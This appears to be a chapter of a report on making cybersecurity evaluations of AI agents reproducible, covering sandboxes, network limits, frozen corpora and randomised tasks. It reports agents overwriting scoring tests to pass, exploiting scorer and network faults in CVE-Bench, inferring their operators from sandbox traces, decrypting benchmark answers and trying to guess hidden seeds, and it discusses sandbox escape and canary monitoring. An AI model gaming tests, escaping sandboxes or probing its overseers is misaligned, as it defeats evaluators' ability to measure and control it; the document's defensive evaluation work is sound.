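An image also has a digest, a long number calculated from its contents with a hash function. Changing a single byte changes the digest, and two different images practically never share one. A team that requests an image by digest therefore gets either the original or an error message. *Sandboxing*, a page in the documentation for AISI's open-source evaluation framework, Inspect, recommends requesting images by digest to evaluators who want to control when their software changes. Inspect's own default image, however, uses a tag that can be reassigned to a different image.

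A digest identifies an image but doesn't preserve it. If the registry deletes the image, other teams have only the Dockerfile, and rebuilding from it may install newer packages. The original team has to archive the image as well as publish the digest.

The agent's tools should be installed in its image beforehand, at stated versions. A lock file helps because it lists the exact version of every package, including dependencies. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, also recommend stating the versions in the prompt. Otherwise, an agent may write a script for a newer release than the one it has and waste steps finding out why it fails.

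Evaluators cannot predict every tool an agent will want. CAISI found that its agents used the internet most often to install software. A frozen mirror, which is a copy of a package repository as it stood on one date, lets agents do this without live internet access. The evaluator points `pip` and `apt-get` at the copy, so every agent can choose from the same thousands of packages, whatever the date of the run.

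In CVE tasks, if the mirror's date is late enough to include the release that fixed the flaw, an agent can still find the flaw by comparing versions. An earlier date excludes the fix but also excludes newer hacking tools. It is probably better to keep a recent mirror and delete the target software's fixed and later releases from it.

### Resetting the target

The evaluator starts new containers from the saved images before each run and deletes them afterwards. Inspect gives each attempt its own sandbox by default. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, does the same and also records which processes the agent started, which files it changed and which connections it opened. Those records come from the system, so they don't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

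Deleting the containers does not always remove data from earlier work, which can remain on shared disks, in outside databases or in a graphics card's memory. In KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics cards, the correct answers stayed in the card's memory, and agents could get them by reading past the end of their own data.

Startup timing can also change a score. In the first version of CVE-Bench, the web application and the scorer started at the same time, and the result could depend on which was ready first. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they removed this race and increased the time limits and the number of retries. Without such changes, a team with a slower computer could run the same images and get a different pass rate.

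### Limiting the network

The safest rule is to block all outgoing traffic except to the target and the frozen mirror. Inspect turns the network off when it generates a container's network settings. But if a task's designer supplies a configuration file, that file replaces all of Inspect's settings, and Docker lets containers reach the internet by default. A designer who writes a file just to give the container more memory, and omits `network_mode: none`, also gives the agent internet access. An evaluator can catch this by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before each batch of runs.

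Some companies offer a web search tool that runs on their own servers, where the sandbox's rules don't apply. An agent with this tool can read a write-up on the web even when its container's network is turned off. *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for METR's evaluation platform, tells evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but in cyber tests it lets agents install packages and visit a list of approved websites. The list allows the legitimate lookups found in CAISI's logs and blocks most write-ups. However, the approved sites can change, so these rules improve validity more than repeatability. Saved copies of the approved pages and a frozen package mirror would improve both.

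Teams can also run the same benchmark under different rules without knowing it. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned only from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had run it without. CAISI now asks benchmark designers to specify what access an agent should have and which rules belong in the prompt.

Prompts also need careful wording. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench told models not to look up any additional information about the vulnerability, even though CAISI considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. A model that followed the rule strictly therefore had less information than one that interpreted it loosely. The new prompt explicitly permits inspecting the source code and forbids looking up exploits or detailed analyses of the flaw.

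### When to use a virtual machine

A container uses the host computer's kernel. The image doesn't include a kernel, so its digest doesn't identify which one the agent used. CVE-Bench's task for CVE-2024-4701 had a problem on modern Linux kernels until version 2.0 fixed it. This kind of fault appears when someone reruns an old image on a new computer.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which the evaluator can save along with the rest of the system. It is the right choice when the flaw is in the kernel, as in SEC-bench Pro's Linux tasks, or when the target runs Windows and the evaluator's computer runs Linux. The evaluator can also save a running system, including its memory, and restore it after an unreliable attack such as EternalBlue crashes the machine.

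The other reason for sandboxing is safety. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) recommends that evaluators consider separately which tools the model has, how hard it would be to break out to the host computer, and what the model can reach over the network. The toolkit supports Docker for simple set-ups, Kubernetes for large numbers of containers, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. In all three, the model and the scaffold run outside the sandbox, and only the model's commands run inside. This makes it harder for an agent to alter the program that scores it.

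*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark AISI built to measure whether agents can break out of containers. An escape is dangerous, and it can also invalidate the evaluation's results, because an agent on the host computer may find the task's answers or files from other runs.

Some systems fall between a container and a full virtual machine. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) lists two kinds: microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines, and user-space kernels, which imitate a kernel in an ordinary program. METR's platform offers both, and its documentation describes their limitations. In some of its microVMs, 32-bit programs won't start, and in others a debugger can attach only to programs it launched itself. Under one strict setting with half a processor, a loop that repeatedly launched programs started about 35 a second,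 compared with about 410 under a looser setting.

These limits could easily change a score. An agent that has to exploit an old 32-bit program would fail immediately, and one that guesses passwords by launching a program for each guess might run out of time. Two teams that use the same image digests can therefore still give their agents different tests if their isolation differs.

### Packaging old vulnerabilities

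Real flaws are harder to package than puzzles because the vulnerable software is often years old. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the work for memory errors in open-source C and C++ programs. It cites earlier research in which bugs failed to reappear more than half the time, even with detailed instructions, unless the compiler settings, library versions and operating system matched exactly.

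They began with 38,201 entries in a public vulnerability database. Only 4,836 had enough documentation, and after the researchers had set up a Docker environment for each and kept those with a usable error report, 898 remained. A team of language-model agents then worked on each candidate in order:

| Step | Share that succeeded, of those that reached it |
|---|---|
| Build the vulnerable program | 81.7% |
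| Trigger the flaw | 39.4% |
| Produce a patch that stops it | 69.2% |

Multiplying the three rates gives 22%, or 200 of the 898. The researchers accepted a case only if they had an input that triggered a memory-error detector in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one. Testing the patched version matters because the OpenSSL script in Chen's audit, which could crash any version of the library, would have passed a test on the vulnerable version alone.

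People then inspected all the cases and found 17 that needed correcting. They also removed official fixes from the bug reports, where developers had often pasted them during discussions, so that an agent asked to write a patch couldn't copy one. The final images contain the code, its settings and the materials needed for scoring, so another team doesn't have to repeat this work.

The 200 cases aren't a fair sample of the original database. Two programs, gpac and ImageMagick, account for 74 of them, and the set includes only cases that language models managed to rebuild. In 2025 tests on the finished tasks, the best agent triggered 18% of the flaws. That score applies to flaws in software that is relatively easy to restore, and it might be higher or lower for the excluded cases.

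Web applications are harder to set up because they often need a database, a server and a working login as well as the vulnerable program. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* used handwritten Docker files for 80 web flaws and checked that each flaw worked. It excluded projects larger than 30 MB to keep the work manageable, which cut the candidates from 744 to 224 before any other checks.

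They then gave the job to the three best of the 20 agents they had tried. The agents did reasonably well on simple flaws in libraries but consistently failed when an application needed several connected parts. Agents often got an exploit to run but didn't trigger the flaw, because they hadn't set up the application properly or couldn't log in. When the researchers left out some of the login details, performance fell by more than 33%.

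Current models would probably do better than these agents from 2025. But the flaws were recent, and the researchers had chosen projects whose vulnerable source code was still available. With older software, the package servers may no longer exist, which is the problem Chen ran into. If a team saves its environment on the day of the test, which takes a few minutes and some disk space, it may avoid days or weeks of work per vulnerability trying to restore that environment three years later.

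### How repairs changed CVE-Bench's scores

Freezing an environment also preserves its faults. Zhu, Jin and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help designers find these faults beforehand. Designers can use it to check, for example, whether old data is cleared before each task, whether agents can reach the answers, and whether the environment is frozen at release. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also suggest writing a program that solves each task in the intended way, to prove that the task is possible, and investigating any odd pattern in trial runs.

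The researchers applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks, including Cybench. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. OSWorld, a test of using computer programs, relied on live websites, and 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had broken because the sites had changed. The researchers say this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. Since the broken tasks were 28% of the total, that figure would be right only if the agent could have solved all of them.

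CVE-Bench had two faults that let agents pass without a real attack. One involved time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker makes a database pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then measures the delay. The scorer checked the database's log for the pause command, `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by putting the command in a part of the query that the database never executed. Version 2.0 requires the agent to extract data from a particular column of the database.

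The other fault was in the network. Some tasks require the agent to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server, but the agent's container was on the same network as that server, so the agent could contact it directly. The researchers became suspicious when an agent using GPT-4o kept passing a task that was supposed to require building a malicious website. They changed the server to accept connections only from the web application.

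Repairing the `SLEEP` fault, which affected nine tasks, lowered success rates by up to 32.5%, and repairing the network fault, which affected three, lowered them by up to 10%. The checklist paper calls the larger figure an absolute drop. It can't apply to the whole benchmark, since nine of 40 tasks can change the overall score by at most 22.5 percentage points. If it applies to the nine tasks alone, the overall score fell by up to about 7.3 points ($0.325 \times 9/40$), which is still a large error for a test of dangerous abilities. Some of the drop may be due to the harder requirement, because an agent that could delay the database may not have been able to extract data from it.

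Version 2.0 also addresses leaks between tasks and from training data. Several tasks use the same version of LoLLMS, a program with more than one flaw, so an agent could attack it through a flaw meant for another task. The researchers blocked the unintended routes in each copy. They also stopped writing passwords and other secrets into the public code, where a future model might memorise them. The containers now generate the secrets from a seed, a starting number chosen by the evaluator, who can change it to get new secrets or reuse it to recreate the old ones.

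Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. An evaluator has to rerun the agent instead of applying the new scorer to old transcripts, because an agent that found the shortcut may have stopped before trying the real attack.

### A sample record of one run

The following record is invented, but it shows what a second team would need in order to repeat one attempt at MOTP:

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
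|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | `example-model-2026-09-14` | A second team tests a different model with the same product name |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, 100 steps, two hours, provider's web search off | The second team allows more steps or leaves web search on |
| Scaffold commit | `3f9c2e1` | The teams use different prompts, memory rules or scorers |
| Image digests and runtime | Agent `sha256:8b1d…`, target `sha256:c07a…`, Docker on Linux 6.8 | An update removes the flaw, or a different kernel breaks the task |
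| Tool versions | Python 3.12.4, `curl` 8.9.1, package mirror of 1 September 2026 | A script that worked in one release fails in another |
| Network policy | Target on port 80 and package mirror only, tested from inside | The agent finds a write-up, or can't reach a tool it had before |
| Date | 3 November 2026, 14:05 to 15:20 UTC | Nobody can link an odd result to an outage or a change in the hosted model |
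| Number of runs | Run 4 of 10, all ten reported | The team publishes its luckiest run, and readers can't estimate the noise |
| Full transcript | Complete log file, with its hash | Nobody can check how the agent got the flag |

A commit hash identifies one exact version of a program's code, so one hash covers the scaffold's prompts, memory rules and scorer if they are all in the same repository. If the agent uses a knowledge base, the record needs a hash for that as well. The snapshot is easy to record, but most of the security papers reviewed by Evertz and colleagues left it out.

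Evaluation software can fill in much of the record automatically. Inspect's log shows the dataset, the scorer, the code version and the amount of text the model processed, according to AISI's *Log Viewer*. It also records changes made during a test, such as a longer time limit set halfway through a batch, which gives the later runs an advantage. AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes how the log stores both the original setting and the change, along with who made it, when and why. Evaluators can also mark individual runs as invalid and record the reason, which would help readers see how a team treated runs in which the agent cheated.

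Even a full transcript can be missing some output, because Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 MB of a command's output by default and don't report an error when they drop the rest. An agent that prints a huge file might miss a line it needs. Another team's agent, run with a higher limit, would see that line, so the limit belongs under "settings".

CAISI encourages evaluators to share transcripts because outsiders can use them to check results long afterwards. When people discovered that agents on SWE-bench could find fixes in a project's saved history, they could go back through the published logs and see which scores this had affected. CAISI suggests sharing solution files only on request or making them hard for automated programs to collect, and the same precautions would suit transcripts of successful CTF runs.

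### Hosted models change and disappear

A team that archives its image still can't archive a model that runs only on a company's servers. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its public service in October 2025, so nobody outside the company can repeat the MOTP run described at the beginning, even though the rest of Cybench is public. A company may also change a model without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists such updates among the reasons identical requests can get different answers.

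Publicly downloadable models avoid both problems, since a team can store the file and publish its hash. Testing one doesn't reveal how dangerous a particular hosted model is, but it can help check whether the environment has changed. If a team runs a stored model alongside the hosted one every time, and the hosted model's score falls while the stored model's stays the same, the hosted model has probably changed and the environment probably hasn't.

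### Identical settings, different output

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, even at a temperature of zero, where it is supposed to pick the most likely next word every time. One reason is rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the last digit of the sum. In double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives $0.6000000000000001$, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives $0.6$.

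Rounding causes variation only when the calculation or its order changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from He and the company Thinking Machines Lab. A server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. A user's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only how the model picks words from the probabilities, not how the server calculates them.

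The differences are tiny, but an agent produces a great deal of text. Suppose a run contains 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and rounding changes the choice of one token in 10,000. The chance that two runs match all the way through is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.14.$$

After the first difference, the agent may type a different command, get a different output and continue from there. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token-level variation on several kinds of chip and found that it was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. When an agent is deciding between two plausible attacks, its token probabilities are likely to be in that middle range.

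A team that runs the model on its own computers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that does the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites this work as evidence that exact repetition is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. The software is slower, but another project, LLM-42, reduces the slowdown by enforcing exact repetition only for the requests that need it.

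Exact repetition is of little use in most security tests. Ten identical runs provide no more information than one, and the agent may have succeeded in that one by luck. An evaluator needs to know how often the agent succeeds, which requires letting its choices vary between runs and counting the successes. Exact repetition is more useful for debugging, such as checking whether a changed tool version caused a particular failure.

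A frozen environment makes it easier to measure how much an agent's results vary because of the model itself. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, and left the temperature at 1.0, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. A security team can do much the same by repeating each task in a closed sandbox before running it on the live web. If the pass rate varies by 3 points between batches offline and by 15 online, the web probably causes most of the extra variation.

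### Answers inside the sandbox

To keep answers out of the sandbox, CAISI removes saved project histories and cleans up configuration files that reveal solutions, but designers can easily miss a leak. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, the scoring files were in a password-protected archive. Agents could still list the file names and overwrite the files without the password, so an agent could replace the tests with ones that always passed and score 100%.

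A sandbox can also reveal a lot about the people who run it. AISI let an agent called OpenClaw explore a sandbox whose only outside connections were internal routes to language models. The agent used domain names, security certificates and other traces to identify AISI, work out the operator's full name and reconstruct a timeline of the team's research. An agent could use such traces to infer that it is in a test and who is running it, even though they don't include a flag. The traces also change with staff and projects, which adds another small difference between runs.

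In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that a sandbox has to be more secure than its target, because a good hacking agent may find the sandbox easier to attack. They suggest hiding canaries, random values that an honest agent has no reason to see, in places such as the scoring system. If a canary turns up in an agent's output, the evaluator knows that the agent accessed a place it shouldn't have and can discard the score. This method misses break-ins to places without a canary, and it can also miss an agent that reads an answer but doesn't repeat the canary beside it.

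They also suggest telling an agent to cheat and seeing whether it can do so within a fixed budget, such as $10,000. This is a good way to find leaks that a designer would overlook. But a stronger model can do more with the same money, so an environment that passed the test in 2025 may fail it in 2026. Evaluators would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, and each fix creates a new version of the benchmark.

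### What an offline agent may lack

An agent that lacks a program it needs will fail every time, so an offline score can be very repeatable and still understate what a real attacker could do. This risk matters more for AISI's tests now that AISI has restricted internet access.

Evaluators can find out what is missing from a sandbox by looking at the requests it blocks. If an agent tries to install a particular code-breaking library on eight tasks, the evaluator can add that library to the image and rerun them. Evaluators need to check for blocked requests deliberately, because someone who looks only at the final scores would mistake the resulting failures for a lack of hacking ability. On METR's platform, for example, an evaluator's list of approved sites replaces the task's own list. If the new list omits a site the agent needs, connections fail inside the run, but the platform gives no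 error message.

CAISI plans to keep monitoring which sites its agents try to reach and to adjust its rules in response. These adjustments are sensible, but they change the test, so the evaluator needs to give each new set of rules a version number and rerun at least one older model under it. Adding tools also doesn't replace the documentation and advisories that an attacker would read, so the evaluator needs a search tool that returns saved documents instead of live pages.

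## Fixed retrieval corpora, released knowledge bases and fresh tasks

Agents can do research without the live web if their search tool returns saved documents. The evaluator collects the documents once, removes any that give away a task's solution, and adds distractors, which look relevant but don't help. The evaluator then freezes the search index and publishes it along with the documents, so the same query returns the same results for every team on any date.

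### Building a fixed corpus

The best-documented example of a fixed retrieval corpus is BrowseComp-Plus, which tests web search rather than security skills. It adapts BrowseComp, the web search test whose answers Claude Opus 4.6 once decrypted. BrowseComp doesn't list the pages that support its answers, so Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, had OpenAI's o3 look for them, then asked 14 students to check whether the pages were enough to answer each question. The students spent more than 400 hours on this, and the new benchmark kept 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions.

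To find distractors, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for these, and saved the results. The final corpus has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of about six documents with evidence and 76 distractors.

BrowseComp-Plus keeps the pages that contain the answers, because finding them is the point of the test. A corpus for CTF tasks would have to leave out write-ups of those tasks. For MOTP, it could include the PHP manual, articles about loose equality and write-ups of other login puzzles. Searching for the task's name would miss write-ups that don't mention it, so designers could also search for the flag and distinctive lines of the task's code.

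A simpler precaution is to let agents search only pages from before the tasks were published. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) did this for 26 long engineering tasks, using a copy of the web from 1 October 2026. The agents that looked for solutions found none.

The researchers also audited 600 search sessions for newer pages, and four returned material that was too new or that nobody could date. In another test, a model using the saved web predicted the outcomes of 150 betting-market questions about as accurately as the market had at the time. With a search tool that only filtered pages by publication date, the model was more accurate than the market, because pages with old dates can contain newer text. A publication-date filter alone is therefore a poor way to keep write-ups out.

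### Changing only the search method

Chen and colleagues ran the same models on the same documents with two search methods. BM25 is an older method that matches words, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares vectors. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly:

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 70% |
| o3 | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 36% |
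| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 29% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about five points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with BM25 but eight points lower with vector search. With 830 questions, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Two teams testing these models on the same corpus with different retrievers could therefore disagree about which model is better.

Other details of the search tool also affect scores. In these tests the tool showed only the beginning of each document, and GPT-4.1's score rose from 35% to 44% when the researchers let the model open whole documents. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes agents that search the same corpus with command-line tools and no index. Hacking agents already have a command line, so they can search this way if an evaluator puts the corpus in the sandbox as ordinary files. The evaluator has to report that as a different set-up.

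The size of the corpus also affects scores. Chen and colleagues added millions of general web pages, for a total of 9,771,311 documents. By their own counts, this is nearly a hundred times the original size, though they call it about ten times. They conclude that the larger corpus doesn't change the ranking of search methods. The ranking held for the two weak models they tested, but for one of them, Qwen3-32B, the advantage of vector search shrank from about seven points to under two.

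Much larger collections are available. *CORE* (2026) reports tests using the BrowseComp-Plus questions with a corpus of 553 million documents. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers a search service over frozen web collections, including one built from pages gathered between 2013 and 2024. A collection like that probably contains write-ups of many Cybench tasks, so an evaluator would have to filter it before giving it to a hacking agent.

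### The closest security equivalents

Nobody seems to have released a fixed web corpus for hacking agents. The nearest equivalents are for threat analysts, who work out which flaws and techniques attackers used. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines CVE records, 321 reports by security companies, and three public catalogues of weaknesses, attack patterns and attackers' techniques. It includes 1,860 questions, such as which type of weakness underlies a particular CVE.

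They tested ten models on a subset of the questions. When a question involved linking an entry in one database to an entry in another, the models averaged about 5% from memory, 65% with ordinary vector search, and 97% with a search method designed for such questions. But search didn't always help. When GPT-5 had to name the attack techniques described in a report, its score fell from 0.83 without search to 0.74 with ordinary search, then rose to 0.90 with a tailored method. (The scores combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.)

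*CortexCTI* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of sources and changed only how the agent accessed them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.609 when it read the raw files and 0.832 with purpose-built search tools and written instructions for using them. The tools alone accounted for about half of the gain.

These databases would be a good start for a hacking corpus, which would also need software manuals, documentation for common tools, and older write-ups. Whether to include the CVE record for the flaw under test depends on whether the agent is meant to exploit a known flaw or discover one.

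### Recording web traffic and replaying it

An evaluator can also run the agent online once, save every request and response, and serve the saved responses in later runs. This preserves exactly what one agent saw, which is useful for auditing a result. *LongSearchEval* (2026), for example, distinguishes between recalculating scores from 1,600 saved runs, which anyone can do, and revisiting the cited pages, which may have changed or disappeared.

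Replay is also good for debugging. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that lets a developer run new code at chosen steps of a failed run while the other steps come from the recording. In full replays, each of six recorded failures came out identically 20 times. But a full replay reuses the model's old responses, so it tests the software around the model and doesn't measure how often the model would succeed. *NovaFabric* (2026) therefore treats sending the same prompt to a hosted model a month later as a new experiment.

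Replay breaks down when a model makes new choices, because it soon sends a query that isn't in the recording. One agent might search for "PHP loose comparison" and the next for "bypass one-time code PHP". GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus. If each search had a 95% chance of matching a saved one, independently of the others, the chance of getting through a question without a miss would be

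$$0.95^{22} \approx 0.32.$$

A new model may also succeed because it searches for something that older models didn't. A recording made with an older model would lack the results of that search, so replaying it would lower the new model's score.

Designers have tried several ways of handling a missing response:

- **Go to the live web.** *SciHazard* (2026) uses web search to score answers about dangerous science. Its designers published their saved searches, and the scorer contacts the search service only when a query isn't among them. Scoring the same answers again should therefore give the same evidence, but a new model's answers will probably prompt new searches.
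- **Make up a response.** *GroupTravelBench* (2026) finds the eight most similar saved requests and has a language model write a plausible reply. It also logs each miss so that someone can fetch the real response later. *StableToolBench* (2024) tries the real service first and invents a reply only if that fails.
- **Return an error.** *Firefly* (2026) does this when nothing similar is on file, and otherwise has a model work from similar saved responses. In its tests, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones.

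In a hacking test, a model that invents responses to unmatched searches could describe a command that doesn't exist and waste the agent's time, or reproduce a write-up from its training data and reveal the solution. Returning errors is safer but makes the agent look less capable than it is, so the evaluator needs to report how many there were. A better fallback is to send unmatched searches to a fixed corpus, which can return something for almost any query.

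### What to publish with a knowledge base

A knowledge base is a small retrieval corpus, so other teams need much the same things to reuse it:

- **The text itself**, as the agent receives it. The designers of *AgentBnB* (2025), a cybersecurity training game, collected 77 public web pages and had GPT-4 turn each into four kinds of notes, such as facts and procedures. Another team could download the same pages, but GPT-4 would write different notes.
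- **Sources and dates**, including the version of any database. *From Attack Descriptions to Vulnerabilities* (2025) specifies version 14 of ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gives the number of entries of each kind, so readers can check that they have the same data.
- **Search settings**, meaning the embedding model, the size and overlap of the passages, the number retrieved, and any model that filters or rewrites them.
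- **A version number and a list of changes**, so that a later paper can say which edition its agent used.
- **What the designers removed, and by what rule.** *MiST* (2026), on training models for security work, reports how many records its designers removed for each benchmark and which CVE numbers were involved.
- **The three scores from the removal test**: full store, matching notes removed, and no store.

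The embedding model is easy to overlook. AgentBnB and AutoAttacker both rely on text-embedding-ada-002, which runs on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI withdrew it, the saved passage vectors would be useless because nobody could turn a new question into a compatible vector. A team can avoid this by using a downloadable embedding model and archiving it with the notes.

Excluding whole competitions from a store of write-ups is safer than excluding individual tasks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) did this when collecting write-ups for training and still had 6,188 from 543 competitions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that when training and test tasks come from the same competitions, a model may improve only because it has become familiar with the format. Retrieved write-ups could easily have the same effect, since one organiser's puzzles tend to resemble each other.

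### Releasing risky material in stages

Some stores contain working exploits that their designers can't responsibly post online. The designers can still immediately publish the source list, the settings, the three scores and a hash of the complete archive. They can give the archive itself to researchers who apply for it, and exploits for recent flaws can follow once most users have installed the fix. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but researchers can use it later to confirm that they received the store the team tested, not an improved one.

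The designers could also put the dangerous material in a separate part of the store and report a score without it. Other teams could then fully reproduce that score without access to the dangerous material. If the score is almost the same with and without the material, the dangerous notes added little to the agent's performance, and other teams have less reason to need them.

When access is restricted, the team decides who gets the archive and has little incentive to approve its critics. Team members also change jobs and stop answering emails, so a university or government institute should hold a copy. A team that won't share the archive at all could run other researchers' agents against it and return the scores. But it would have to remove the retrieved notes from the transcripts, which would make it hard to check how an agent had succeeded.

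### Competitions whose solutions don't exist yet

Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to test agents in live competitions, before players publish write-ups. Even with full web access, an agent will find no solution online unless a player leaks one. They chose five of 192 online competitions held between January and August 2025 and entered two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, each with three models. With three attempts per task, the agents solved an average of 6.3% of the live tasks, compared with 14.4% on the older NYU CTF Bench.

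D-CIPHER's success rate was more than twice as high on the older tasks as on the live ones, but it had no web search tool in this comparison, so the gap doesn't show how much looked-up solutions inflate scores. Its models may have remembered solutions from training, or the live tasks may have been harder. Ratings on CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, suggest that the difficulty was similar, but Lee and colleagues consider the ratings too coarse to be conclusive.

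The researchers also report that the three models ranked in the same order on both sets of tasks. The live percentages fit 176 tasks, so the models would have solved 25, 22 and 18 out of 352 with both agents' results combined. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. They couldn't repeat the runs enough times to calculate reliable error bars before the competitions ended.

Nobody can recreate the original conditions once write-ups appear, and the servers often disappear. When Lee and colleagues checked which software the 192 competitions had used, they couldn't tell for 73 of them because the site had gone offline or restricted access. Even tasks packaged for reuse can be incomplete. The researchers found problems such as missing Docker files in 26 tasks from the NYU CTF Bench.

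With the organisers' permission, an evaluator who plans ahead could archive a competition's servers and files and pair them with a web corpus that ends the day before it began. A second team could later test the same model snapshot under nearly the same conditions. Entering the same downloadable model in every competition would also show whether the tasks had become harder.

### Private tasks and randomised details

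Wang and colleagues and Kouremetis and colleagues both recommend unpublished tasks to guard against looked-up answers. The owner can rerun private tasks for years, which isn't possible with a live competition, but other teams can't run them and have to trust the owner's scoring. Testing can also make the tasks less private, because a hosted model's provider receives them and an agent with web access may put parts of them into a search engine.

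A compromise is to publish the tasks but score agents on hidden cases, as Cole and colleagues did. In one task, an agent designs an aircraft, and a private simulator flies it in 34 conditions the agent hasn't seen. On average, models scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on those they could practise on. A security test could similarly let agents practise on a public network and score them on a hidden one.

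Tasks with randomised details can be fully public. A program can generate a new flag for each run from a seed, as CVE-Bench 2.0 does with its passwords, so an agent that copies the flag from a write-up gets no credit. This would have stopped most of the cheating in the NYU tests where D-CIPHER had web search. Some agents might still have followed the write-up's method, which works when only the flag changes. Changing the flaw would prevent that, but it could make the task easier or harder, so designers would have to test each variant.

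The evaluator can publish the seeds after the test so that others can recreate the same tasks. Until then, the seeds have to be too long to guess. In Cole and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol twice tried and failed to work out hidden answers by testing possible seeds. An agent with enough computing time could search all of the roughly four billion values of a 32-bit seed, but not those of a 128-bit seed.

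| Method | Can the agent look up the answer? | Can the same team repeat the test? | Can another team reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corpus | Only if the designers missed a copy | Yes | Yes, with the same documents and search tool |
| Live competition | Rarely, until write-ups appear | No | No |
| Private tasks | Rarely, unless the tasks leak | Yes | Only if the owner grants access |
| Randomised details | Not the flag, but perhaps the method | Yes, with the same seeds | Yes, with the generator and seeds |

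Combining methods addresses more problems than using one alone. For example, if tasks are randomised and the corpus is fixed, an agent gets no credit for submitting a flag that the designers failed to remove from the corpus.

### Does a fixed corpus understate what agents can do?

A frozen corpus lacks advisories published after its cutoff date, which an attacker can read. An offline score could therefore be far too low for flaws disclosed after that date. The date matters much less for older techniques. PHP's loose equality, for example, has been a known problem for years, so a corpus from 2024 would cover it as well as today's web does.

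Some evidence suggests that strong models lose little without fresh information. Cole and colleagues ran five models on all their tasks, eight times with the saved web and eight times without search, and found no measurable difference in the average score. Few agents chose to search. When the researchers told two models to do research first on five of the tasks, nearly all runs searched, but still with no measurable gain. In the runs they reviewed, the agents' final work used 180 ideas from the web, 132 of which also appeared in the same model's offline runs. The tasks were in engineering, though, and hacking depends more on details such as which version of a program has which flaw. The experiment also didn't include the live web.

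A saved collection can make a test easier. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared one model's scores with saved and live search results. The scores were almost identical on tests that didn't depend on search, such as GPQA (54.3 with both), but moderately lower with live search on two research-heavy tests. The saved collection returned mostly relevant documents, while live results were less predictable. An evaluator who uses a saved collection therefore can't assume that the model would score at least as well with live search.

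Evaluators can answer the objection by reporting separate offline and online scores. The offline score comes from a closed sandbox with a fixed corpus, and other teams can reproduce it if they can still get the model. The online score comes from the same model snapshot and scaffold with live search, and it applies only to the date of the run. The tool names should also be the same in both settings. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) describes a search tool that keeps the name `web_search` when it switches to saved documents, so the agent's instructions don't have to change.

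Online results should include both a pass rate and a clean solve rate. Suppose an agent passes 35% of 40 tasks offline and 50% online, with an online clean solve rate of 38%. The 15-point gain includes both looked-up solutions and legitimate research. If the agent would have failed every task on which it looked up a solution, legitimate research added only about three points. If it could have solved the ones it passed without the solutions, research added up to 15.

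Neither figure is reliable without enough runs. If outcomes vary as much as they did in the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, one attempt at each of 40 tasks in both conditions gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the difference. Five attempts per task reduce this to about six points, enough to detect the 15-point difference but not the three-point one. The online attempts should also be spread over several dates, and the evaluator can record the search provider and the time with each set of results, as *VistaHop* does.

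The corpus needs occasional updates, perhaps once a year. Each update needs a new version number and, like any change to a test, a rerun of at least one older model.
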